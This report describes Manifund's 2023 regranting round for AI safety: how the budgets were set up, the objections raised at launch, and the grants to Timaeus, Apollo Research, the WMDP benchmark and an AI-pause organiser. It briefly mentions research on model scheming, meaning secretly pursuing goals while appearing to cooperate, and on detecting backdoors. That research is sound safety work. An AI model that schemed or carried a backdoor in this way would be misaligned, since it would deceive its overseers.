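# Manifund's 2023 regranting round

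## How the round was set up and how a grant was made

Manifund is a small US charity that runs a website for funding charitable projects and tests different ways of deciding who gets the money. In the second half of 2023 it ran a regranting round. In regranting, a donor gives parts of a budget to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who each decide alone which projects to fund. The 2023 regrantors had about $1.9 million between them. Most of it went to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. An anonymous donor, whom Manifund calls D, supplied $1.5 million, and Manifund added the rest.

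### Manifund and the Future Fund's model

Manifund grew out of Manifold, a company whose website lets people bet play money on future events. In 2022 Manifold set up a charity so that its traders could turn their winnings into donations. The charity has 501(c)(3) status, the US tax exemption that limits lobbying and forbids support for election campaigns. It became a project in its own right in January 2023, when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted to try out impact certificates. These are shares in a charitable project that investors buy at the start. If a funder later awards the project a prize for what it achieved, the investors collect. Austin Chen, a cofounder of Manifold, brought in the programmer Rachel Weinberg, and they had a working site within two weeks. The first trial paid out $30,000 to 20 forecasting projects. Weinberg worked full time and Chen about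 half time, and according to Manifund's review of 2023, they were still its only staff at the end of the year.

After the trial, Manifund had to wait months for the projects to be finished before anyone could judge them. It had a website and a charity that could legally pay people, which is most of what a regranting program needs.

The FTX Future Fund had pioneered regranting the year before. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, was its main funder, and it aimed to give away at least $100 million in 2022. It set aside more than $100 million for over 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Its staff screened each recommendation mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million by mid-June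 2022. One of these was a $1 million investment in Manifold.

The fund's staff liked regranting best of the models they had tested. They thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, but estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by dollar value, without giving the regrantor's opinion any special weight. So the regrantors seem to have contributed more by finding projects than by recognizing merit the staff would have missed. The staff made these judgments when the program was a few months old, before most of the projects had produced anything.

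The program never got a proper review. FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation letter that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had committed to.

Applicants then turned to the remaining funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects working on catastrophic risks. Asya Bergal, its departing chair, describes the strain in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Applications increased, decisions became harder because there was less money, and the aftermath of FTX's collapse took up at least one fund manager's time. She reports a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023 and an all-time average of 54 days. Ten of those sixteen months came before the collapse, so the median doesn't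 show how much responses slowed afterwards. The only evidence of that is her judgment that the fund had become much less reliable since. The fund also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its bar (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023), and one applicant reported getting no reply in four months.

Manifund's founders had themselves faced long waits as applicants. Lightspeed Grants also saw an opportunity to make grants faster, and in June 2023 it opened a $5 million round that offered some applicants an answer within 14 days.

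### D and the two pools of money

The idea for the round came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been on the Future Fund's staff until the resignation. He asked whether Manifund would organize regranting in the Future Fund's style, and in May 2023 he introduced its founders to D. (Aschenbrenner later held one of the large budgets himself.)

Manifund has said little publicly about the donor, D. D liked the Future Fund's setup, wanted to choose which regrantors to fund, and provided $1.5 million for 2023. In a discussion at the launch, Chen guessed that D had neither the time nor the interest to follow the grants closely, and one regrantor said the cohort's focus on AI safety was roughly what D had wanted.

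D nominated five regrantors, each with a budget of up to about $400,000. Manifund thought five were too few for a lively discussion among regrantors and a broad range of grants, so it chose eleven more and gave them about $50,000 each. It paid for these smaller budgets from its own funds, not D's, mainly using a general support grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which finances work on catastrophic risks. The eleven budgets totaled about $550,000, more than the roughly $400,000 in the pool, because Manifund expected some regrantors to drop out or do nothing.

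D picked people with strong credentials, while Manifund deliberately included people with little or no record of making grants, on the theory that a few excellent picks would make up for the rest. Manifund called this "hits-based delegating".

Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023) lists a third source of money alongside D and SFF, $500,000 from the Future Fund. That grant was made in 2022 for the traders' donation program. Chen wrote at the launch that Manifund had spent only about $120,000 of it and planned to fund the regrants from the other two sources. He did not rule out using the remainder for something else, but called the ethical questions thorny.

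Manifund launched the round publicly in July 2023, with 14 regrantors and about $2 million to give away over six months. According to Manifund, the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million in the same length of time. In *Manifund Regranting Program*, an application to Lightspeed Grants, Chen called funding in effective altruism (the movement most of these funders belong to) "overly centralized, opaque, and glacial" and said he hoped to move about $10 million by the end of the year. Lightspeed turned him down, as did Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy and the largest funder of AI safety work, which Manifund had asked for $5 million. Manifund approved four more regrantors from a public application, and some of the original ones withdrew. Its review lists five large and eleven small regrantors for the year.

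### From conversation to payout

Most grants were supposed to start with a conversation. A regrantor might already know a researcher who needed money, or might approach someone to suggest a project. Anyone could also post a proposal to the open call, Manifund's public listing, where regrantors and individual donors could fund it, much as on Kickstarter.

One of the first grants came through a personal connection. Adam Gleave, one of D's regrantors, had mentored Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, who wanted to write introductory material on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. Gleave recommended a $10,500 grant and posted his reasons on the project's page. He wrote that interest in the theory had risen sharply among AI safety researchers and that a good introduction could save them a lot of time. Farrugia-Roberts knew the literature from his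 master's thesis and had teaching experience.

Gleave had to write up the grant because Manifund's rules required the site to show who gave the money, who got it, how much, for what project and why. Manifund then checked that the grant was legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. Individuals and registered charities were eligible, and companies could be eligible after further checks, but political campaigns were not. Regrantors could fund their own projects, though Manifund promised to examine those grants more closely. It reserved the right to veto any grant for any reason but said it would defer strongly to the regrantor's judgment.

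Once Manifund approved a grant, it credited the money to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdrew it. Manifund expected all of this to take less than two weeks after the first conversation. (That was a forecast at the launch. By 2025, Manifund (2025) wrote, it could get money into a bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation when it had to.)

By contrast, at the Long-Term Future Fund, where Gleave had once been a fund manager, a lead investigator scored each application from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average cleared a threshold. As money got tighter, the threshold rose from 2.0 before November 2022 to 2.5, and then to 2.9 by the second half of 2023. If the investigator gave a project 5 and two colleagues each gave it 1, the average would be 2.33, enough to pass under the first threshold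 but not the later ones. A regrantor as enthusiastic as that investigator could simply make the grant, though colleagues with doubts, who might be right, would have no vote.

In practice the contrast was smaller than you'd expect from the voting rule. Bergal wrote that by then only one manager looked at most applications, with the chair giving them a second look, and she mentioned turning the fund into a collection of independent regrantors as one possible reform. But Manifund regrantors had their own budgets, which fund managers did not. Regrantors could promise someone money before that person had applied anywhere, and they weren't working through a queue of hundreds of applications.

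### Objections at the launch

The sharpest complaint in the comments on Manifund's launch post was about the founders. Chen and Weinberg each had a $50,000 budget, and they had married the month before. An anonymous commenter pointed out that Weinberg was young and had no record as a grantmaker, and asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word.

Chen replied that he had hired Weinberg for her programming, after checking with Alexander and the charity's board of advisors. The budgets were meant to let the two of them use their own product and find its problems. Weinberg said she had been uncomfortable with the idea and at first told Chen no. She agreed that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker. But making real grants had led her to fix many small things on the site, and she argued that the money would otherwise have sat in a bank account.

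Another commenter asked why $10,000 wouldn't be enough to test a website. Chen answered that $10,000 pays for a month or two of someone's salary, which is a single grant. That is a fair reason to want more than $10,000, but it doesn't fully justify $50,000 each for two people. Chen also said that he had told Manifund's primary donor in advance, and one commenter thought the donor was the person with standing to object. Telling the donor only partly answers the objection, because the founders' budgets came from the pool that Manifund financed itself, mostly with SFF's grant.

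Another criticism was that drawing regrantors from one social circle wastes much of their advantage, which is supposed to be that they know people and projects a central funder doesn't. One commenter saw nobody from Africa or Latin America, few people from Asia, and too few women and scholars from the humanities. A regrantor answered that he did live in Latin America and that it had basically no effect on what he funded. His reply suggests that residence is a poor stand-in for knowing different people, but also that he hadn't brought in a different set of projects. Manifund conceded the point about geography, calling the cohort "extremely US/Bay Area-centric" and asking people elsewhere to apply. A week later it added Renan Araujo, who had contacts across Southeast Asia, India and South America.

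Regrantors also worked for free. The Future Fund had paid its regrantors according to how much they granted and how good the grants were. Ozzie Gooen, who had worked on the Long-Term Future Fund, urged Manifund to pay its regrantors too once the sums grew, because the work is hard. Chen didn't know whether to pay by the hour, by the grant or by commission, and he suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives, so he put off the decision.

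Manifund's public proposals also raised privacy concerns. One early proposal was for a person's medical expenses, and commenters worried about what a later search for a recipient's name would turn up, especially if the name was unusual. Chen thought that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private apart from truly dangerous information, such as how to build a bomb. He put the chance that Manifund would change its approach within a year at about 30%. Meanwhile, it sent sensitive proposals to the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF and Coefficient Giving. This had a drawback, since slow answers from existing funders were part of the reason for the round. It probably affected more than a few people. In *April 2023*, the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count 52 recipients who asked for no public report, against 327 grants paid. Bergal believed that dropping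 compulsory publication had brought her fund better grants.

Gooen's last worry was that regrantors might not spend their money, as had happened at the Future Fund, where more than half of regrantors had made no grants by June 2022. Chen called this one of his top concerns. He had handed out the budgets a few weeks before the launch, and grants were already coming in more slowly than he had expected. Manifund's *What we're funding (week 1)* put the total at about $70,000 after the first week in public. Chen guessed that regrantors were busy, that write-ups took time, and that people were playing "funder chicken", each waiting for somebody else to pay first. He scheduled an evening video call for everyone to write up their grants together. This did not solve the problem, and much of D's money was still unspent in December.

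## What the regrantors with large budgets funded

The five people D nominated were Evan Hubinger, Tristan Hume, Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Hubinger did safety research at the AI company Anthropic, and Hume worked there on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Gleave ran FAR AI, a research nonprofit he had cofounded, and Hendrycks ran another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI, which Manifund named in 2023 among its regrantors' employers. (On a later list, Manifund describes him as an investor, which he became afterwards.)

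By Manifund's count, the regrantors with large budgets had a pool of about $1.4 million, initiated five grants and supported 15. Manifund had hoped for more activity. It concluded that people with such strong credentials are busy, and that $400,000 isn't enough to make looking for projects worth their time. Hubinger was the exception, making nine grants in technical AI safety, and Manifund raised his budget by $50,000 so he could make more.

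| Regrantor | Main grants | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Jesse Hoogland's team, later Timaeus | $100,000 | Six-month test of developmental interpretability |
| Hubinger | Damiano Fornasiere and Pietro Greiner | $60,000 | Mathematical definitions of empowerment and disempowerment |
| Hubinger | Lawrence Chan | probably $25,000 | Three months of independent research |
| Hume and Hubinger | Apollo Research | about $300,000 | More staff for a new group that tests AI models |
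| Hume | MATS | $150,000 | Training new AI safety researchers |
| Aschenbrenner | Projects mentored by Ethan Perez | $400,000 | Computing power and other expenses |
| Gleave | Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | $10,500 | Teaching material on singular learning theory |
| Hendrycks | WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | Test questions about dangerous knowledge |

D's grants come to about $1.2 million. Roughly $1 million of that went to MATS (a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors), people doing research through it, and groups its alumni had helped found. Critics at the launch had complained that the regrantors came from one social circle.

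### Hubinger's rule about mentors

Hubinger wrote on Manifund's *Agency and (Dis)Empowerment* page that he thought completely independent research was rarely a good idea for junior people, so he looked for researchers who had a mentor with a solid research record to oversee their work.

The $60,000 grant on that page fits the rule. Fornasiere, a PhD student in mathematics, and Greiner, a master's student, wanted to define mathematically what it means for one agent to disempower another. In one of their early definitions, B disempowers A if different behavior by B would have let A make a different decision and end up better off. Researchers at Google DeepMind had agreed to supervise them. Of the grant, $30,000 supported the two for six months, $10,000 covered trips to London, and $20,000 went to tax.

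Hubinger wasn't sure what anyone would do with such a definition, but he saw little risk in it and thought it might help people build tests for agency in AI models. The pair later reported that they had stayed in London three times with their supervisors, reviewed the literature and come up with several candidate definitions, and were still working on a conference submission.

Hubinger made an exception for Lawrence Chan, who had left the AI testing group now called METR to look for neglected research directions on his own. Chan had a solid record, and someone Hubinger trusted had recommended him. On Manifund's *Exploring novel research directions in prosaic AI alignment* page, Hubinger wrote that he would have funded the full $30,000 but was running out of money. Manifund recorded donations of $25,000, $4,800 and $200. The largest was probably Hubinger's, because Marcus Abramovitch, who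 ran a crypto fund and held one of the small budgets, wrote that he had given the last of the required funding.

Chan had planned to work mainly on adversarial training, or training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Other groups took up the subject in the meantime, so he switched to the theory of interpretability, which led to two papers. One tested whether the length of a mathematical proof about a model's behavior can measure how well someone understands the model. This worked on very small networks that pick out the largest of several numbers, but Chan doesn't expect formal proofs to scale to the most advanced models. The other paper described how a network might compute with more concepts than it has neurons. Chan, who had no mentor, had these two papers while the supervised pair were still preparing theirs. But he was much more experienced, and two grants are far too few to test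 the rule.

Hubinger also matched Abramovitch's contribution to a $30,000 project by Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple on steering models by altering their internal activations. He gave to Apollo Research and MATS as well. Over 2023 and 2024, he and another regrantor, Joel Becker, supported ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology.

### What Hoogland's team set out to test

Manifund has since highlighted Hubinger's $100,000 grant to Jesse Hoogland's team more than the others. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS and knew the work of others on the team. According to its Manifund proposal, the team had no other funding but had applied to Lightspeed and SFF. Rachel Weinberg offered to add 10% to what others gave. Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, a codirector of MATS, also contributed. Jesse Richardson puts the regrantors' total at $143,200 in *What makes a good "regrant"?*.

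Most interpretability researchers look for the parts of a trained network that do a particular job. Developmental interpretability is the study of how those parts form during training, as a way to understand the trained network. Hoogland's team suspected that these parts form in phase transitions, relatively sudden changes in how the network computes. If so, researchers who could detect the transitions would know when to look, and could study a large network one change at a time.

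The team planned to start with models whose inner structure other researchers had already worked out. It would measure each model throughout training, look for signs of a transition, and identify which weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were involved. Then it would compare what had formed at each transition with the structure of the finished model. The test cases included toy networks that store more concepts than they have neurons, and the induction head, a part of a language model that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. The team also promised a confidential assessment of whether its research might help make AI systems more powerful. It expected to know after six months whether the approach was worth pursuing.

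The reason to expect sudden changes came from singular learning theory. A network can usually perform the same computation with many different settings of its weights, so counting the weights exaggerates its complexity. The theory uses another measure of complexity and weighs it against error:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

F is the free energy of a solution, and a learner that follows Bayes' rule favors the solution with the lowest F. n is the number of training examples, and L is the solution's average loss, or error per example. λ is the learning coefficient, which measures complexity and is low when many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well. The logarithm is natural.

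Suppose a network could settle on either a simple solution or a more accurate one, whose loss is lower by 0.01 but whose λ is higher by 10. With n training examples, the second solution's accuracy lowers its free energy by 0.01n, and its complexity raises it by 10 log n. With 1,000 examples, these effects are 10 and 69, so the learner prefers the simple solution. With 20,000 examples, they are 200 and 99, so it prefers the accurate one. The preference changes at about 9,100 examples, where both effects are 91, even though the solutions themselves stay the same.

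The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner that receives more and more data, whereas developers train networks by adjusting the weights in many small steps. A network trained this way may not go through the same transitions, so the team needed experiments.

### What Timaeus found

The team launched Timaeus in October 2023. Its 2024 funding application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, reports that the team and its collaborators had developed a way to estimate the local learning coefficient, a version of λ for the particular solution a network has reached, and had applied it to models with hundreds of millions of parameters. It also reports that the researchers found phase transitions in toy networks and could detect them.

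Larger models had no transitions as sharp as those in the toy networks, but *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), by Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues, showed that their training still passed through distinct stages. In some of these, the learning coefficient fell substantially while the loss barely moved. The network was changing how it computed, which someone watching only the loss would have missed.

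In another study, Liam Carroll, Hoogland and Murfet found a trade-off much like the one in the worked example. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to solve regression problems from examples in the input. The trade-off during training was between a simple, general method with a higher error and a more complex solution that fitted the particular training data more closely and had a lower error.

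Timaeus concluded that it had shown the approach to be viable, which seems fair for a six-month test. But the proposal had given reasons to believe that phase transitions "dominate the training process", and for larger models the team ended up with a looser claim about stages. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund's staff, wrote in 2025 that research seemed to have confirmed that phase transitions exist and are significant. That claim is stronger than Timaeus's own summary, and he admitted that he wasn't well placed to judge the research.

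Adam Gleave was more doubtful. He helped fund Timaeus in 2024 and praised the team for producing research quickly, but he wrote that he didn't understand singular learning theory well enough to say whether the approach would work. He had seen other elegant theories of neural networks, such as the neural tangent kernel, explain less than people hoped, and he wanted more evidence before believing in this one. If it turned out to be a dead end, he expected Timaeus to notice and move on. Gleave disclosed that he advised the team informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR AI's office space.

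The 2024 application asked for $670,000 to turn the theory into safety tools, and Timaeus received $80,680. By about the start of 2025, it could estimate the learning coefficient in models with billions of parameters. It hoped to use this to distinguish models that had memorized a benchmark from models that could really solve the problems. It never published that project, partly because other researchers had taken up some of the key ideas. It also didn't build the detector it had planned for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off. Someone else later detected backdoors using a closely related measure.

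In 2023 the Timaeus team expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years. Its most direct attempt so far may be *Patterning* (2026), which targets biases in reward models, the models that score another model's answers during training. According to *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Timaeus announced in June 2026 that it was merging into Resolution, a new organization with $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

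Hoogland says Manifund's money was Timaeus's first research funding and let the team start months earlier. He is "pretty sure" that it played a significant role in winning later grants, because other funders could see who had backed the work and why. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got the later money anyway.

Gleave's $10,500 grant to Matthew Farrugia-Roberts contributed to the same research. Farrugia-Roberts became a coauthor of *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* while working independently, and by 2024 he had joined Timaeus.

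### Computing power for Perez's projects

Aschenbrenner gave $400,000 to several MATS projects, the largest sum any regrantor gave to a single cause. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, was mentoring the projects, which ran experiments on language models. A shortage of computing power and paid access to models was holding them up. Perez contacted Aschenbrenner, who recommended $200,000 within a couple of days. Two months later, Aschenbrenner saw that the projects had made progress and still needed money, so he gave another $200,000.

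Aschenbrenner relied mostly on Perez, whose enthusiasm he gave a lot of weight. He thought the research directions were worthwhile, but he expected the scholars to be "pretty junior" and much of the benefit to come from what they learned. A committee would probably have moved more slowly, and speed mattered a lot to people who had a few months in a program and no computing power.

This grant's results are harder to trace than those of Timaeus. In 2026, Manifund listed the best of its early grants and left this one out, despite its size. The omission is weak evidence of failure, because the money paid for experiments across several projects and Manifund had no single organization whose growth it could point to. Improvement in a junior researcher's skills would be even harder to see.

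### MATS and Apollo Research

Hume gave $150,000 to MATS itself. He had visited the program and been impressed by the people. In a comment on Manifund, he cited Marius Hobbhahn, whose interpretability research at MATS had helped inform the strategy of Hume's team at Anthropic, and who then cofounded Apollo Research. Hubinger and six individual donors brought the total to about $190,000. Weinberg noted that the two regrantors from Anthropic seemed willing to pay for the talent MATS brought to their company. She meant it as praise, but it also means that they had a professional interest in the program beyond its value to D.

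MATS continued to grow, but this grant probably had little to do with it. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supported MATS in November 2023 and later gave $2.3 million for a single cohort's research projects. In 2025 Manifund wrote that it was less excited about Hubinger's grant to MATS than about his grants to people he had mentored there, who had less money. The same reasoning applies more strongly to Hume's larger grant.

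Hobbhahn and his colleagues launched Apollo Research in May 2023 with eight people, to test whether AI models are safe and in particular whether they deceive their users. Hume admired the founders' earlier research and thought a group in London could hire good people who would struggle to get an American visa.

By then Apollo had about $2 million. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a startup grant of $1,535,480 in June, and SFF had given about $500,000. In replies on Manifund's *Apollo Research* page, the group said this would pay its existing staff for about a year, and that it wanted money for three more positions. Several funders had held back because they assumed someone else had covered the gap, a version of the "funder chicken" that Chen had noticed among his regrantors. When some people worried that Apollo would grow too fast, it answered that it had more experiments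 planned than people to run them, and that it could stop hiring at any time, whereas finding a new employee took about three months.

Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch agreed to fund Apollo together. According to Manifund's payment record, Apollo received $310,249 at first, including payments of $200,000 and $100,000 that almost certainly came from the two regrantors with large budgets. Smaller donations, some of them after 2023, brought the total to $339,409. Manifund now puts the regrantors' contribution at $335,000. Apollo budgeted about $200,000 a year for each employee, so the initial $310,249 would cover three new people for about six months. That amount was roughly an eighth of what Apollo had raised.

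Apollo has since built early tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. By 2026 it had about 40 staff. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a further $2.2 million in funding. Manifund finds this grant less exciting than some of its others because larger funders had already backed Apollo. The regrantors probably helped Apollo hire sooner, but it would very likely have existed and grown without them.

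### The WMDP benchmark

Hendrycks's $190,000 reached a PhD student and an undergraduate in January 2024, after the year-end rush to spend the remaining budgets. They used it to pay consultants to write questions about dangerous knowledge in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 3,600 questions became the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Manifund calls it the standard test of hazardous knowledge in research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model.

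Researchers give a model the questions before and after they apply an unlearning method. If the method works, the model's score should fall toward what it would get by guessing, while its scores on unrelated subjects stay about the same. A low score shows only that the model no longer answers these questions correctly. It might still have knowledge that further training or a cleverly worded question could bring back.

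Of all the large grants, the one for WMDP has the clearest link between the money and a finished product, since writing thousands of expert questions costs a lot and the grant paid for it. But Hendrycks was also one of the benchmark's authors. In 2025 Richardson criticized a later $250,000 grant from Hendrycks to a publishing project at his own center. He argued that a donor who likes the center's work can give to it directly, and that regranting is more useful when an expert finds projects the donor wouldn't have known about. Hendrycks objected that the publishing project was only weeks old, and that WMDP would have been a better example because it had similar characteristics and more time to prove itself. WMDP does have the better record, but Richardson's doubt about what D gained from using a regrantor applies to it too.

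## What the regrantors with small budgets funded, including AI pause organizing

Manifund took a chance on people new to grantmaking by giving them small budgets. As a group, these regrantors were very active, although some did nothing or withdrew. Manifund counts 11 grants that they initiated and 41 that they supported, compared with 5 and 15 for the regrantors with large budgets, who had more than three times as much money. By those counts, most of the projects that the regrantors with small budgets supported had started with someone else, such as another regrantor or an applicant on the open call.

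The open call brought in 150 proposals. Manifund set it up to give regrantors more projects to choose from, and was surprised when about 40 individual donors, most of them strangers, also gave a total of $95,000, including a single $25,000 donation from Dylan Mavrides. Chen spent half of his budget on projects he found through the open call. But screening the proposals constantly took up staff time, and many of the projects were weak or a poor fit.

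Manifund had also hoped that good grants would persuade donors to add to the regrantors' budgets, but very few did. Donors who came to the site mostly wanted to pick the projects themselves, so Manifund still had to find other money for the small budgets.

### Tools for interpretability

One of Chen's open-call grants was $2,500 in July 2023 for Neuronpedia, then a game about interpretability. It was the project's first funding. Neuronpedia later became open-source infrastructure for interpretability research, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic use, and received funding from SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. The $2,500 can't have paid for much of that. At most it helped the project get started and showed later funders that someone had taken it seriously.

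Marcus Abramovitch, who was new to grantmaking, made a larger grant the same month, giving $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had been doing interpretability research on his own for six months. Mavrides's $25,000 also went to Bloom. Bloom maintained TransformerLens, a popular software package for studying the insides of language models, and Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, had recommended him.

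According to Manifund, the grant paid for another six months of research. Bloom used the time to release SAE Lens, a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. He also worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a set of such autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, and collaborated with Neuronpedia. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. With his record and Nanda's support, he might well have found money elsewhere, though perhaps not as quickly.

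### Becker's grants

Joel Becker, who joined a week after the launch, made eight grants totaling about $51,000. He looked for projects that other funders might miss because they were too small or politically awkward, or because the people behind them didn't know they should ask for money.

Robert Long studied whether AI systems could be conscious, thought there was a worrying chance that they soon would be, and had ideas for experiments. He needed a desk, access to models and very little engineering time, but wasn't sure he should ask for them. Becker found this "preposterous" and gave him $7,200, enough for him to spend five weeks on research instead of job applications.

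A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Eleos carried out the first welfare evaluation that an AI company had commissioned for one of its leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". Grantees tend to be generous when they thank their funders, but Becker also says Long would not have asked for any money without him. This is therefore one of the better examples of a small regrantor changing what happened, though five weeks of salary is a small part of what it took to build Eleos.

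Becker's largest grant was $17,550 for ChinaTalk. Jordan Schneider was running it part time on about $35,000 a year and doing paid consulting to support himself. Manifund was its first outside funder, and with Hubinger's contribution the regrantors' total reached $38,000 by August 2024, which let Schneider do less consulting. When Becker looked back on the round, most of the grants had attracted significant money from other funders, with ChinaTalk the notable exception. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and funding from Coefficient Giving, among others, and it reported on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media did.

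Becker and Renan Araujo also set up the Aurora Scholarship for people who were Chinese nationals or had lived in China. They invited nine people recommended by a trusted source and offered $2,400 to $4,800 for a research project on AI safety or governance. Alexa Pan received $3,000, half from each regrantor, to write an explainer on CNCERT/CC, China's national center for responding to internet emergencies. Manifund was impressed that the two regrantors had created an opportunity themselves, as it had hoped regrantors would.

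Becker also gave $10,000 to Greg Sadler's organization GAP and $8,000 to ALERT, a project of Nuño Sempere, another regrantor with a small budget. He thought Open Philanthropy had more or less declined to fund both. Zhonghao He got $1,750 to map the links between neuroscience and interpretability. The recipient of the last grant, $2,500 for a forecasting site called The Base Rate Times, had not yet claimed it when Becker wrote about the round.

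### Biosecurity and a cavity-preventing bacterium

Gavriel Kleinwaks, the only regrantor who specialized in biosecurity, spent $41,700 of her $50,000 on one project. Its founders wanted to persuade the British government to adopt clinical metagenomics and far-UVC as defenses against pandemics. Clinical metagenomics sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample, so it can detect a germ nobody was looking for. Far-UVC is a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air. The founders had to submit their proposal by October, and Kleinwaks thought it was a rare chance for a cheap win. Becker had spotted the project but had a conflict of interest, so he passed it to her.

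Manifund also invested about $40,600 in Lantern Bioworks, a company working on a genetically modified mouth bacterium meant to prevent cavities. The money came from two regrantors, one of them Chen, and eight individual donors. Because Lantern is a business, Manifund bought a right to future shares instead of making a grant. Lantern soon obtained the bacterium and started giving it to people, including Manifund's founders. The founders disclosed this when they praised the company as being on a good path to curing cavities, but supplying the bacterium to customers doesn't show that it works.

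### Elmore's proposal for an AI moratorium

Holly Elmore asked for $85,000 through the open call to organize public support for a moratorium on frontier AI, the most advanced models. She was an evolutionary biologist who had helped run Harvard's effective altruism group and then researched wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. The budget covered six months: $50,000 for her salary, $10,000 for travel, $10,000 for events and other expenses, and $15,000 as a buffer. She raised $5,310, about 6% of her request. Becker gave $2,500 of this, and Chen also contributed.

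Chen had called Elmore's record stellar in a newsletter. A commenter who called himself a fan of Elmore objected that Chen probably didn't know her work at Harvard, and said he expected her to mostly fail because most advocacy does. Elmore took the criticism well and agreed that her work at Rethink Priorities hadn't been unusually important. In her application, she said she most lacked AI expertise, but she didn't think an organizer needed much of it.

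Manifund's 501(c)(3) status was a bigger problem because it limited lobbying, though Manifund could still pay for public education. Elmore worried that her proposal was out of scope and discussed it with the staff. On July 7, 2023, she rewrote it to include only activities that a 501(c)(3) charity could fund. Her Manifund page still listed demonstrations, press articles, a discussion forum and "stunts" such as suing AI companies for building weapons of mass destruction. She warned that some of this might count toward Manifund's lobbying limit, and said Manifund's money would not go directly to lobbying or political campaigns.

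She also opened a separate fundraiser for individual donors, where she could be more direct about politics. She suggested letter-writing parties and reminders to call senators. GoFundMe's *Organizing to pause the development of AI* shows $7,356 from 33 donors toward a $10,000 goal. That was more than she raised on Manifund, but the two together covered only about 15% of her $85,000 budget. Greg Colbourn, an individual donor, had already given her enough to live on for two months.

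The low total on Manifund doesn't necessarily mean that regrantors thought the idea was bad. For a while nobody knew how much of it Manifund could legally fund, and no small regrantor had enough money to cover the full budget. Of the five people who did, three worked at companies whose AI development she wanted to stop.

### The case for popular pressure

Elmore took the environmental movement as her model. She argued that its political power comes largely from people who aren't experts but understand the main issues, join organizations and vote accordingly, and that AI safety had no such supporters. She thought the message "Pause until it's safe" could spread widely without much harm. She didn't want to ask such voters to take on the technical problem of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), because it is easy to misunderstand. She wanted people to stop asking whether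 the public had a right to interfere with AI progress and start expecting companies to show that a model would be safe before they went on.

In a comment on Manifund (2023), Elmore contrasted this "outside game" with the "inside game" of working with companies and officials. She gave the example of the animal movement, where The Humane League negotiates with companies for modest reforms such as larger cages. She thought its success depended on groups like PETA, which make much more radical demands in public. AI safety groups, she said, were trying to play the inside game without anyone playing the outside game. Several people had told her they were afraid to do things AI companies disliked, because the companies might stop cooperating with groups that test their models. She questioned how good those tests could be if the testers depended on the companies' goodwill.

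Elmore thought the public was ready. Earlier that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, had published an open letter calling for a six-month AI pause. Many people in effective altruism called the letter unrealistic, but Elmore thought it had been extremely effective because it made the danger a mainstream subject and revealed broad public support for a pause.

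Her proposal also addressed objections, of which the most serious technical one is hardware overhang. While a moratorium stops companies from training larger models, chips could keep accumulating and researchers could keep finding better algorithms. If the available hardware grows fourfold during the pause and algorithms become four times as efficient, the first training run afterwards could be effectively sixteen times as large as the last one before it, and society would face a sudden jump instead of gradual progress.

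Elmore took the risk of an overhang seriously but saw no better option, because she didn't believe researchers would solve alignment without more time. She thought governments could also restrict work on algorithms, though less easily, and that such restrictions would become easier to imagine once a moratorium was a mainstream idea. But limits on large training runs are easier to enforce, so they would probably come first, and the overhang would build up while governments worked out how to control algorithms.

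Others feared that an extreme demand would hurt the chances of moderate ones. Elmore expected it to help them, because a group asking for less looks reasonable when another group asks for a lot. Scholars of social movements call this the radical flank effect. Her animal welfare example illustrates the effect but doesn't prove it, because the reforms might have succeeded without PETA.

Another worry was that campaigning would damage honest debate, because people who think about public relations start to slant what they say. She replied that a campaigner can be completely honest about a moratorium, which is much simpler to explain than alignment. But she conceded that bringing the issue into politics might have "many toxic effects".

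### PauseAI US

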